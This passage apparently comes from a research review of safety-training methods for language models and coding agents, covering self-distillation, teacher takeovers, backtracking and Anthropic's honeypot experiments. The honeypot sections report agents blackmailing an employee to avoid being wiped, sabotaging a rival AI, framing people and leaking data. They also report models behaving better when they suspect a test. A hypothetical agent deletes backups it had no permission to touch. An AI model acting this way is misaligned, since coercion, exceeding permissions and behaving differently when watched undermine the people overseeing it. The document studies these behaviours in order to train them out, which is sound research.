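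The decline beyond 512 tokens fits another result from Liu and colleagues, who had the untrained model begin an answer to a harmful question and let the instructed copy finish it. The longer the untrained model's opening was, the less often the copy steered the answer back to safety, which makes the copy a poor teacher on long unsafe prefixes. EOPSA starts with answers of 128 tokens and allows longer ones only when the copy can steer at least 75% of them back to safety, which happened after 50 training steps in their main example. The same problem could affect agents, whose prefixes often contain thousands of tokens from their own earlier steps.

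EOPSA also discards most of the remaining tokens. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but just over half of the divergence among those tokens came from differences unrelated to safety, such as punctuation and phrasing. Using word lists that a language model prepared in advance, EOPSA trains only on positions where the two versions' most likely tokens indicate a turn towards refusal, an examination of the request's intent, or a mention of risk. For Qwen3-1.7B, this left 7.4 tokens per answer, compared with 654 for ordinary on-policy self-distillation on the same questions.

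Liu and colleagues tested the other methods in the same setup. Each cell shows the share of harmful questions the model handled safely, the share of harmless questions it refused, and its average reasoning accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| STAR-1's teacher answers | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
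| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

EOPSA was the safest in all three columns and kept the most reasoning ability. But the ranking of the older methods differs from Fu and colleagues' ranking. ThinkSafe kept slightly more reasoning ability than OPSA on both Qwen models, and it refused fewer harmless questions than any other trained model. Training on the teacher-written STAR-1 data lowered the reasoning score of Qwen3-1.7B by 5.5 points and that of R1-Distill-7B by only 0.4. Differences of about a point are weak evidence, because individual reasoning scores had standard deviations of up to 3.6 points over three runs.

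The token selection accounts for most of EOPSA's gain over ordinary self-distillation. Training only on function words and punctuation, which the selection discards, still raised Qwen3-1.7B's safety from 54.4% to 75.6%. Training on words that signal an inspection of intent raised it to 89.3%, even though answers averaged fewer than one such token each.

Word lists would be hard to adapt to tool use. In the disk-space run, the folder name in the delete command determines whether the action is safe, and no list prepared in advance would contain it.

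### One teacher, writing or scoring

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two conditions with the same teacher: one where the teacher writes the text, and one where the student writes it and the teacher scores the student's choices. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety data in its training from the start, which its developers made by rewriting unsafe web pages into safe text and refusals. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is an ordinary model of the same size and isn't a reasoning model. Both conditions use the teacher's probabilities at each token and mix in standard instruction data to preserve general ability.

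After this training, the researchers fine-tuned every model on harmless school mathematics, a step that often weakens safety. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers before and after that step.

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Student, SafeLM writes the text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Student, SafeLM scores the student's text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
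| Student, ordinary safety-trained teacher scores its text | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SafeLM after the same safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

The two uses of SafeLM look equally good immediately after training. But after the later mathematics training, the student that learned from teacher-written text gives harmful answers three times as often as the other student.

Scoring the student's own text didn't help by itself, since the student with the ordinary teacher ended up slightly worse than one without distillation. The advantage required both the student's own prefixes and an unusually robust teacher. When a tenth of the later training examples were harmful, the student scored by SafeLM gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for one with ordinary safety training. When a fifth or more were harmful, the two performed about the same.

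### Writer, prefixes and signal

These comparisons change up to three things at once: who wrote the text, whose prefixes the model trains on, and whether the target at each position is one sampled token or a full distribution over tokens.

| Method | Who writes the text and its prefixes | Target at each token |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, STAR-1 | Teacher | The teacher's sampled token |
| ThinkSafe | Frozen model with the instruction | Its sampled token |
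| OPSA, EOPSA | Model in training | The instructed copy's full distribution |
| SafeLM as writer | Teacher | The teacher's distribution |
| SafeLM as scorer | Model in training | The teacher's distribution |

The swap between Qwen3 and R1-Distill best isolates the effect of who wrote the data, because the instruction, filter and type of target stay the same. Training on another model's text reduced reasoning ability, though it sometimes improved safety more than training on the model's own text. The swap changes the prefixes inside each answer as well as the targets, because every token is also part of the prefix for the next one.

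For the type of target, the best evidence is ThinkSafe's KL variant, which gained 1.5 points of reasoning and 3.3 of safety from a full distribution on harmless answers. It is one small model, and the researchers didn't apply the change to refusals. In theory, the type of target shouldn't matter with enough samples. For a prefix $h$, a teacher $q$ and a model $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\big[-\nabla\log p(v\mid h)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

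Training on a sampled token gives the same gradient on average as training on the full distribution, but with more noise. ThinkSafe samples only one answer per question, so this noise could matter, especially at the opening tokens, which determine whether the model complies.

Shang and colleagues' pair of conditions comes closest to isolating the effect of the prefixes, but the two also use opposite directions of KL divergence. That difference may be minor, because safety scores ranged only from 88.2 to 88.8 when Fu and colleagues tried each direction and the average of the two on Qwen3-0.6B. They didn't test whether the direction affects how well safety survives later training.

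OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe could come from the prefixes, the type of target, the extra instruction for harmless questions, or any combination of these. Scoring ThinkSafe's fixed answers with OPSA's instructed copy would separate the effect of the prefixes from that of the other two, but none of the four papers reports that experiment.

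## A stronger model that takes over partway through the agent's run

In a takeover, the agent starts a task and a stronger model, the teacher, writes every action after the switch. The agent's earlier actions are kept, as in a single-step correction. Lauffer and colleagues tried this on coding agents and called the resulting data on-policy expert corrections. Training on a mix of takeovers and the teacher's complete runs gave better results than training on the complete runs alone. Training on the agent's own successful runs, which were closer to the agent's behavior than either takeovers or the teacher's runs, made their larger agent worse.

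### How the runs are made

Each task is a software bug with unit tests that check the fix. The agent acts until a randomly chosen turn from 0 to 30, and the teacher then continues in the same environment. In the main experiments, the teacher is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reads the agent's whole history, reformatted to match its own prompt and tool calls, and is not told that another model wrote it.

The researchers discard any run whose fix fails a test and any run that the agent submits before the teacher takes over. They mask the loss on the agent's turns, so the agent trains only on the teacher's turns.

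DAgger collects a single action from the teacher at each state. If the teacher instead continues to the end, it produces a finished run that the tests can score. But only the teacher's first action then follows a prefix written entirely by the agent. If the switch comes after turn 15 and the run lasts 45 turns, the prefix of the last action contains 15 turns by the agent and 29 by the teacher. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover such data.

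In the paper's example, a tool that checks YAML files fails to accept a list of files to ignore. The agent spends 29 turns searching the code and rereading the same three files in small pieces. The teacher takes over, reads two more pieces, and notices that the code accepts only a single string. It then writes a script that reproduces the bug, fixes the code and runs the tests.

### The gap between agent and teacher

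Lauffer and colleagues measured how far two agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, drifted from the teacher over the course of a run. They collected 50 runs per model on ten problems. The Fréchet distance from the teacher dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Lauffer notes that the two agents drifted by similar amounts despite their difference in size.

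This measurement supports switching at many different turns, since a prefix from turn 25 is much less like the teacher's than one from turn 5. It doesn't show that training on takeovers closes the gap, because the paper doesn't repeat the measurement after that training.

Li and colleagues let trained 4-billion-parameter agents act on 100 problems and measured the average KL divergence from agent to teacher at each token. For an agent trained on the teacher's complete runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. For agents trained on takeovers or on turn-by-turn mixtures, it stayed near 0.10. Mixed runs therefore seem to help an agent keep imitating the teacher in situations the agent reaches by itself.

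### Results on real software issues

The 32-billion-parameter agent had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that the agent solved after further training.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 teacher runs | 40.0% |
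| Takeovers and teacher runs, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |
| Takeovers and teacher runs, with loss on the agent's turns too | 31.8% |

In the fairest comparison, which used nearly equal numbers of runs, an agent trained on 961 takeovers and 961 teacher runs solved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 teacher runs, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. In early experiments, mixing the two also worked better than using either alone.

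A gain of this size could partly be luck. In its tests of coding agents, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two evaluations of the same model could differ by up to 4.8%, and that models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1% on average. The baseline is uncertain too. An existing model trained on about 5,000 of Claude's runs scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues evaluated it, but its developers had reported 40.2%.

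However, other results are consistent with this. With a weaker teacher, takeovers raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues. Li and colleagues also tested takeovers. Their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 24.5% of tasks, 1.6 percentage points more than after training on complete teacher runs, and their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3%, 3.9 points more.

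### Closeness isn't enough

Lauffer and colleagues also trained each agent on its own successful runs, which amounts to filtered resampling with unit tests in place of a safety critic. The smaller agent improved little, if at all, and the larger one became much worse.

Those runs are about as close to the agent as training data can get. The larger agent succeeded in 36% of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every problem, the least-KL result would put its successful runs only about 1.0 nat from its ordinary behavior, totaled over dozens of turns. The targets in the takeovers and teacher runs were almost certainly further away, because another model wrote them, but they helped by adding competent behavior that the agent rarely produced.

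The masking result is further evidence. When the researchers also trained the larger agent on its own turns before the switch, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely above its score before the extra training.

The earlier gradient argument, that a model's own samples should have almost no average effect, covers only unselected samples at the very start of training. Here the agent trained on the same selected runs three times, so it could learn their particular detours. Including its own turns in the loss also reduced the weight of the teacher's turns. GPT-5 sorted the failed fixes by cause. Failure to follow instructions accounted for 47% of them in the unmasked agent, compared with 41% before the extra training and 24% in the best masked agent, so the unmasked agent seems to have kept its old habits.

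The 7-billion-parameter agent solved 17% of tasks with or without masking. The harm from an agent's own turns therefore depends on the model and the data, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Runs that pass the tests and still do harm

Some of the damage comes from training on runs that contain loops. Open models often get stuck rereading files, but they can still fix easy bugs. Such a run passes the tests, and training on it makes looping more likely. The researchers therefore removed any run that repeated an identical action three times in a row or used a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row.

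The rule caught only 45 of the larger agent's runs (3.6%) and 260 of the smaller agent's (8.5%). Leaving those runs in lowered the larger agent's score by 3.6 points, about 40% of its gain from training. It lowered the smaller agent's score by 6 points, to 11%, which was below its score before training.

The rule may not work as described. In the YAML run, the agent reads files 27 times in a row before the switch, so the filter should have removed the run, but the paper presents it as part of the training data. Perhaps the filter checked only the teacher's part, or the example predates the filter.

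### Keeping mistakes in view but out of the loss

Studies of teachers' own mistakes also support masking. Even a strong model makes invalid tool calls on the way to a correct fix. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) compared three ways of handling these steps: training on them, deleting them, and keeping them in the prefix while masking their loss. Masking worked best for both 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. If a mistake is deleted, the agent no longer sees what the next action was responding to.

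*SWE-Lego* (2026) gained more than 2 points from the same kind of masking. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on another coding agent, masks failed turns for the same reason. *Agentic-R1* (2025) excludes wrong reasoning from the loss when a correction follows it.

These methods mask steps according to their quality, whereas Lauffer and colleagues mask everything the agent wrote. Masking only the agent's bad turns would keep more training data, but they don't test this, and it would require a way to find those turns. *SWE-Lego* searches for error messages from the terminal, which works for a malformed command. In the disk-space run, deleting the backups produces no error message, so a safety critic would have to decide which turns to mask.

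### When to hand over, and how often

Lauffer and colleagues split their takeovers into three groups by the turn at which the teacher took over, and trained one agent on each group, using 372 takeovers and 372 teacher runs. Training on takeovers at turns 0–6 gave a score of 31.0%, turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. They conclude that later switching helps more, but the scores differ by at most eight tasks out of 500, and all three are close to the 31.2% before training. The late group also leaves out runs that the agent finished early, so the groups differ in more than timing.

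Switching back and forth between the agent and the teacher may matter more. In Li and colleagues' mixed runs, a random draw decided whether the agent or the teacher acted at each turn. These runs beat their takeovers by 2.8 points with the 4-billion-parameter agent and 2.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. The teacher supplied the target at every turn in both methods. The 4-billion-parameter agents from the two methods had almost the same KL divergence from the teacher, so that measure doesn't explain why one solved more tasks.

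### The teacher's own unfamiliar territory

A stronger model that takes over partway has to continue from a prefix it would never have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backtracking When It Strays* that this makes the stronger model (the teacher) unreliable, and they call the problem "reversed exposure bias". They studied mathematical reasoning, where the weaker model (the student) writes steps of text instead of taking actions.

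Their measurements are weak evidence for this claim. The student gives its own tokens a higher probability than the teacher does, but on average this is true of any two different models, because the expected difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The measurements also show that the teacher's predictions after student-written text differ increasingly from its predictions after its own text, but the changed predictions could still be good.

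*Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having a stronger teacher model finish answers that a student model had started. The teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 65.3% of the MATH-500 problems by itself. It solved 62.7% when it took over after 100 tokens from the student, and 51.75% after 300 tokens, barely more than the 50.95% the student solved alone. Both models were small, and a much stronger teacher might recover more often.

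It is less clear whether this decline harms training. Zhou and colleagues trained the student with the teacher scoring only the first 100 tokens of each answer. When they trained a small set of added parameters, scoring the first 100 tokens gave 65.85%, compared with 62.35% for scoring whole answers. When they trained all the weights, scoring whole answers did slightly better, with 58.2% against 56.2%.

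Several later papers look at the cause:

- *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher's accuracy falls markedly with prefix length when the student's answer is wrong. It therefore uses the full answer for training only if the student succeeded.
- *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) replaced some tokens of a correct prefix with random ones and found that the teacher predicted the correct next token less often, which isolates the effect of the prefix from the difficulty of the problem.
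- *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's predictions after an error as a mixture, in which some of the probability goes to continuing the error and some to turning back.
- *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a student only on problems it was failing. The student moved closer to the teacher while its accuracy on new problems fell, which fits the idea that the teacher was partly endorsing the errors.

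Agents pose a further difficulty because an early mistake also changes what the environment returns. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) makes this argument for multi-turn agents and intervenes selectively instead of trusting the teacher equally at every turn.

The YAML run contains a mild example. The agent was reading a configuration file in blocks of 50 lines, and the teacher's first two actions were to read the next two blocks. Both count as teacher turns, so both would enter the loss.

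Taking over partway through a run may also be harder than starting from the beginning. The problems for the larger agent came from Claude's earlier successful runs, yet only 62.3% of the takeovers succeeded. This comparison is imprecise, since one past success doesn't mean that Claude would solve the problem every time.

One remedy is to first train the teacher to reach correct answers from student-written openings, as *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) does. That paper finds that a teacher's score on whole problems poorly predicts how well it continues work that it didn't start. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning.

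### Going back before correcting

Wang and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and give it a better prefix. For each step the student writes, they compute

$$V=e^{-\ell_T},$$

where $\ell_T$ is the step's average surprise per token under the teacher. A value near 1 means that the teacher would have written much the same thing. The student may continue as long as $V$ stays above a boundary

$$\gamma=\gamma_0\,e^{-\alpha H},$$

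where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's predictions at that point, and $\gamma_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The boundary is lower where the teacher sees many reasonable ways to continue, so the student has more freedom there.

When a step falls below the boundary, the method searches the steps so far for the largest drop in $V$, considering only drops that start from a step above its own boundary. The teacher then writes a solution from the clean prefix before that drop, without seeing the student's later steps. The training text is everything the student wrote, including the bad step, followed by the word "However," and the teacher's solution, so the student still learns to recover from a flawed prefix.

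In one of the paper's examples, the student has to minimise $x^2-2x$ for $x$ between $-2$ and $a$. The student's four steps have values of 0.54, 0.86, 0.61 and 0.41, and the last is below its boundary of 0.48. The largest drop, 0.25, comes at the third step, so the teacher restarts after the second step, in which the student correctly found the lowest point of the curve.

But the step that triggered the correction correctly observed that the answer depends on whether $a$ is at least 1. The boundary detects text to which the teacher assigns low probability, and such text isn't always wrong. By the paper's formula, training also includes every student step that passed the boundary. The third step therefore stays in the loss even though the method identified it as the cause of the drop, whereas Lauffer and colleagues would have masked it.

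The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the much larger Qwen3-32B as teacher. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The scores in the AIME columns are averages over eight attempts per problem. The first four scores in the last column combine the paper's separate results for five difficulty levels.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
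| Teacher's solutions | 21.3% | 24.2% | 70.6% |
| Student's own correct solutions | 21.7% | 21.7% | 70.6% |
| Teacher replaces each step it finds too unlikely | 24.2% | 27.5% | 79.6% |
| Full backtracking method | 34.2% | 31.7% | 85.6% |
| Without backtracking | 30.8% | 27.9% | 82.8% |
| Without the student's flawed steps | 32.1% | 29.6% | 83.6% |
| With a fixed boundary | 32.5% | 29.2% | 84.0% |

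Removing backtracking hurts performance most, which supports the argument about the teacher's prefix. But backtracking accounts for only 2.8 of the 15 points that the method gains over the teacher's solutions on MATH-500. Most of the gain remains when the teacher steps in immediately and continues from the flawed prefix.

Another comparison weakens the argument further. With a smaller student and teacher, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's full answers without a clean prefix. It scored 32.9%, 30.4% and 79.2% on the three tests, while backtracking scored 33.8%, 31.7% and 79.0%. If bad prefixes seriously corrupted the teacher's scores, backtracking should have done clearly better. Backtracking's practical advantages are that it needs less memory and produces ordinary text for fine-tuning.

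### Takeovers when the agent's action is unsafe

None of these experiments measured safety, and the unit tests would miss most unsafe actions because they check whether the code works, not whether the agent had permission for what it did. Suppose the agent deletes the backups at turn 12, the teacher takes over at turn 13, and the run ends with plenty of free disk space. A test for free space would accept it. Masking keeps the deletion out of the loss, but the agent would still train on a teacher that carries on as if nothing were wrong. A safety critic therefore has to read the whole run, including the masked part. It could still accept a run with a harmful prefix if the teacher stops and tells the user what happened. Such runs would supply examples of disclosure, which other correction methods often lack.

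Random switching also suits ordinary mistakes better than rare dangerous ones. With 31 possible switch points, only about 3% of takeovers would begin at turn 12, where the teacher has to make the decision that the agent got wrong. Earlier switches may avoid the situation, and later ones come after the harm. As an alternative, Lauffer suggests switching when the agent gets off track, and for safety data a critic could choose that moment.

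The teacher's trouble with flawed prefixes could be more serious here. If the history includes a remark that the backups look old and safe to remove, the teacher may mistake this for its own earlier conclusion and delete them too. Developers can check for this before generating data by cutting unsafe runs at several points, letting the teacher continue from each in a sandbox, and counting how often it acts safely. If it acts safely much less often when it takes over after the remark about old backups, developers should switch to the teacher earlier or warn it in the prompt that the history may contain mistakes. This warning would be a removed instruction, with the usual risks.

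Backtracking is harder to transfer to agents because their actions, unlike mathematical steps, can have side effects. Suppose a developer restores the environment to a point before the agent deleted the backups and lets the teacher continue from there. The teacher's run is real, but joining it to the agent's full history with "However," would create a false record, in which the agent deletes the backups and the next directory listing still shows them. The method works unchanged only if the agent's steps after the restore point only read data. After any other action, the developer has to either cut the unsafe steps from the record or have the teacher continue from the state those steps left.

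## Rewritten answers against filtered samples in Anthropic's safety training

Safe answers can be poor training data, just as coding runs that pass their tests can still teach an agent to loop. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of well-behaved answers. Some sets barely changed how often the model misbehaved, while others nearly eliminated the misbehavior. In the best sets, Claude wrote the answers itself, with better guidance.

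### Staged dilemmas

The tests are honeypots, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. They were developed from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study set in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent has the goal of serving American interests. Company emails show that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. The agent can accept being wiped or blackmail Kyle to prevent it.

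Kutasov and colleagues average the results of three such tests, in which the agent can blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases before the extra training.

For training data, Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 responded to them, and a language-model judge kept the responses that avoided the unethical option, which is ordinary filtered resampling. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced misalignment only to 15%. Filtering by the score of the preference model (the model that rates answers during Anthropic's usual training) worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at identifying good behavior in these situations.

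They then added an instruction to the system prompt when sampling and removed it before training, as ThinkSafe does with its refusal instruction. The best of the seven instructions they tried describes an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, argues against rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to humans. The same kind of filter removed misaligned responses, and training on the rest reduced misalignment to about 3%.

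| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Its own safe responses to honeypots | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Safe responses under the best removed instruction | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| "Difficult advice", described below | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results. But this check doesn't control for response length, and responses written under the instruction may be longer.

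Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, attributes the 3% result to "rewriting the responses". The technical version describes new samples drawn with an instruction that was later removed, so the comparison is between two kinds of filtered resampling. The rewriting came later, in the difficult-advice data.

### Acceptable and instructive corrections

The filter passes both of the following sample responses because neither model does anything wrong, but their reasoning differs. Without the instruction, a model that assesses damaged ships considers sabotaging a rival system. It spends most of its answer on its goals and the rival's safety record, then rejects sabotage in one sentence. With the instruction, a model in a different scenario considers altering performance data. It recognises that this would falsify records, says the metric is unfair, and decides to raise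 the problem through proper channels.

A correction is acceptable if it contains no unsafe behavior, and instructive if training on it makes the agent behave better in other situations. In the disk-space run, one agent might clear the cache and leave the backups alone only because it never noticed them. Another might clear the cache and explain that it is leaving the backups alone because it has no permission to delete them and can't find another copy. A safety critic would accept both runs, but only the second shows the agent what to consider when the folder names change. FATE's verifier also scores task completion, but that score doesn't show why the agent left the backups alone.

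The least-KL result helps explain why the plain samples taught so little. With $\alpha$ again the probability of a safe response and $p_S$ the model's own distribution over safe responses, the average push at the start of training is

$$\sum_{y\in S}p_S(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\nabla\log\alpha.$$

On average, then, training only makes safe responses more likely as a group, and it pushes up the model's raw score for choosing safely with strength $1-\alpha$. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of 100 scenarios much like these. If that rate held for every training prompt, the strength would be 0.11, and the filtered responses would be only 0.12 nats from the model's ordinary behavior, so they would contain little that the model didn't already do.

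The instruction changes this by making one kind of safe response common. Suppose the model openly weighs the ethics in 5% of its ordinary responses but in nearly all of those it writes under the instruction. Training would then push it towards open deliberation with a strength of about 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, since the researchers didn't report how often the model deliberated or how likely it was to write each response.

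### The difficult-advice data

Training on near-copies of a test can fix the test without fixing the model. Kutasov and colleagues found that the honeypot data did not reduce misalignment in their held-out automated audits. They therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The guidance came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, including how to weigh helpfulness against other values. The data took six steps to make:

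1. Claude draws up principles from the constitution, so that different prompts can address different parts of it.
2. For each principle, Claude invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the draft and rewrites it, for example by cutting details that a real user wouldn't give.
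5. Claude answers under a removed instruction that includes a relevant part of the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to follow it more closely.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and the architect suggests 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks why an automated response caused a blackout in 2019, suggests automating only the easily reversible measures, and says operations staff and executives should take part in the decision.

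Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also had the best overall misalignment score in an older version of the automated audit. In the researchers' example from the blackmail scenario, the model lists five options, rejects blackmail as coercion, and accepts the wipe as a legitimate company decision. It had learned from examples of advice to users and applied what it learned to its own actions as an agent.

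Leaving out step 4 raised misalignment from 1% to 2%, which is within the error bars. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues credit that step with a 19-fold reduction. That factor is sensitive to small changes in the full procedure's 1% rate. If the rate were 2%, the reduction would be about tenfold, but the difference in percentage points would still be large. Without the final rewrite, the data improved the model by only 3 points, compared with about 21 for the full procedure.

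The answers from step 5 were already generated with an instruction that was then removed, so this method doesn't guarantee instructive data. It worked much better on the honeypots, where the instruction's wording and the task were both different. The final rewrite also lets the writer compare a finished draft with the constitution, which sampling doesn't allow. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models will be able to combine the two steps.

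Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data. The researchers preferred Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, because Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misalignment. The result therefore supports thorough rewriting but doesn't show that it requires a stronger teacher. The extra quality came partly from the constitution, another kind of outside guidance. The experiment also doesn't show that a stronger teacher would have done worse, since no dataset used one.

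### Are the stated reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. The two comparisons fit this conclusion well, but neither isolates the effect of the reasons. An instruction to be honest and transparent can change a response's tone, length and choice of action as well as its explanation, and the final rewrite could also have improved the advice. A cleaner test would keep each recommendation fixed and delete the reasons, or replace them with equally long reasons that don't support it.

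Another of their findings suggests that surprise matters too. They report that training on highly aligned responses lowers misalignment more when the training prompt includes an instruction to "stop at nothing" than when it doesn't. The responses contain the same reasons as before but are less expected after such an instruction, so training on them probably changes the model more.

Text can also carry a disposition without stating reasons. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write tool-use runs that included harmful steps, such as lowering the priority of another service's process. Gemini then made an edited set by removing those steps, and wrote a third set that was harmless from the start. Each set had about 1,000 runs, with tool calls and results but no written reasoning. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set and measured how often each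 resulting model leaked confidential information in a scenario from Anthropic's suite.

| Training runs | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| With harmful steps | 24.9% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful steps, the obvious minimal edit, made almost no difference. Runs written without those steps from the beginning did less damage. The remaining tool calls seem to have kept the influence of the original prompt, perhaps in their order or arguments. A critic that checks only for harmful actions would have accepted the edited runs.

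The setup differs in important ways from correcting an agent's own failure. Gemini wrote the runs on request, the edit deleted steps without replacing them with better ones, and training on any of the sets made leaking more common. Dixit also tested only one model, with a single prompt per scenario. Masking the loss on the remaining steps might have reduced the damage, but Dixit didn't try it.

Still, the result offers another explanation for Claude's improvement. If a prompt that encourages harm can affect a whole run, a constitution in the prompt might affect a whole answer, including the parts that don't discuss ethics. Dixit cites earlier work in which a teacher model passed traits to a student through unrelated data when the two shared a base model. A self-rewrite meets that condition, so it could pass on both good and unwanted habits from the rewriting prompt.

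### What the tests leave open

The difficult-advice data consist of chat answers, and in the honeypot data the agent responds to a situation someone else wrote. Neither dataset includes corrections to an action partway through the agent's own failed run, so the comparisons cover only the choice of training targets, as in the other chat studies.

The researchers also turned extended thinking off in these datasets, so the reasons appeared in the visible response instead of a separate reasoning trace. An agent that thinks privately before it acts might need the reasons elsewhere, because an explanation written for a user could have less influence on its decision.

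A more serious problem is that a model may recognize a staged test. In the 2025 study, a model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on the synthetic honeypots, misbehaved in none of 100 similar scenarios, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to that suspicion, misbehavior rose to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing random signals of the same strength had no such effect. On a separate set of tests about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

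Anthropic chose not to report full results from the suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it doesn't trust them to represent behavior in real extreme situations, according to a company passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. More recently, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

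This weakens the 3% result more than the difficult-advice result, because training on thousands of near-copies could teach a model to recognise the type of scenario. The advice data contain no honeypots for the agent itself. But the researchers didn't report how often any of these experimental models suspected a test.

### Can a complete rewrite stay close to the model?

The plain filtered samples were closest to what the model would normally write and did little, while the rewritten answers worked best. These results seem to favour training data further from the model's usual output. A defender of on-policy data could reply that when a model rewrites its own answer, the edit distance could be large but the surprise per token low, because the same model chooses all the words. ThinkSafe's self-written refusals, for instance, were much less surprising to the model than a teacher's answers.

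The reply is plausible, but Claude wrote the final version with a draft and a section of the constitution in its prompt, so that version could be unlikely given the question alone, like the rewritten mathematics answers that Wang and colleagues studied. Small differences also add up over a long answer. If a typical answer has 800 tokens at 0.50 nats each and the rewrite has 800 at 0.55, the rewrite is 40 nats more surprising in total. That difference is small compared with those for many teacher-written answers, but much larger than the 0.12 nats estimated for the filtered samples.

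Anthropic could check this by measuring the surprise of the step 5 drafts and the step 6 rewrites under Claude Sonnet 4, given only the deployment prompt. If the two were similarly surprising, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to distance, and the content of the rewrites would be the more likely cause. If the rewrites were more surprising, extra surprise in the sentences that weigh the options could be part of what the training is meant to teach, while extra surprise in the greeting or formatting would probably be a side effect.

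To test whether it helps for Claude to be the writer, the researchers would need a matched comparison in which a different model rewrites the same drafts using the same section of the constitution. They would also need to measure the trained models' performance in mathematics and coding. FATE also lacks a matched comparison of this kind.
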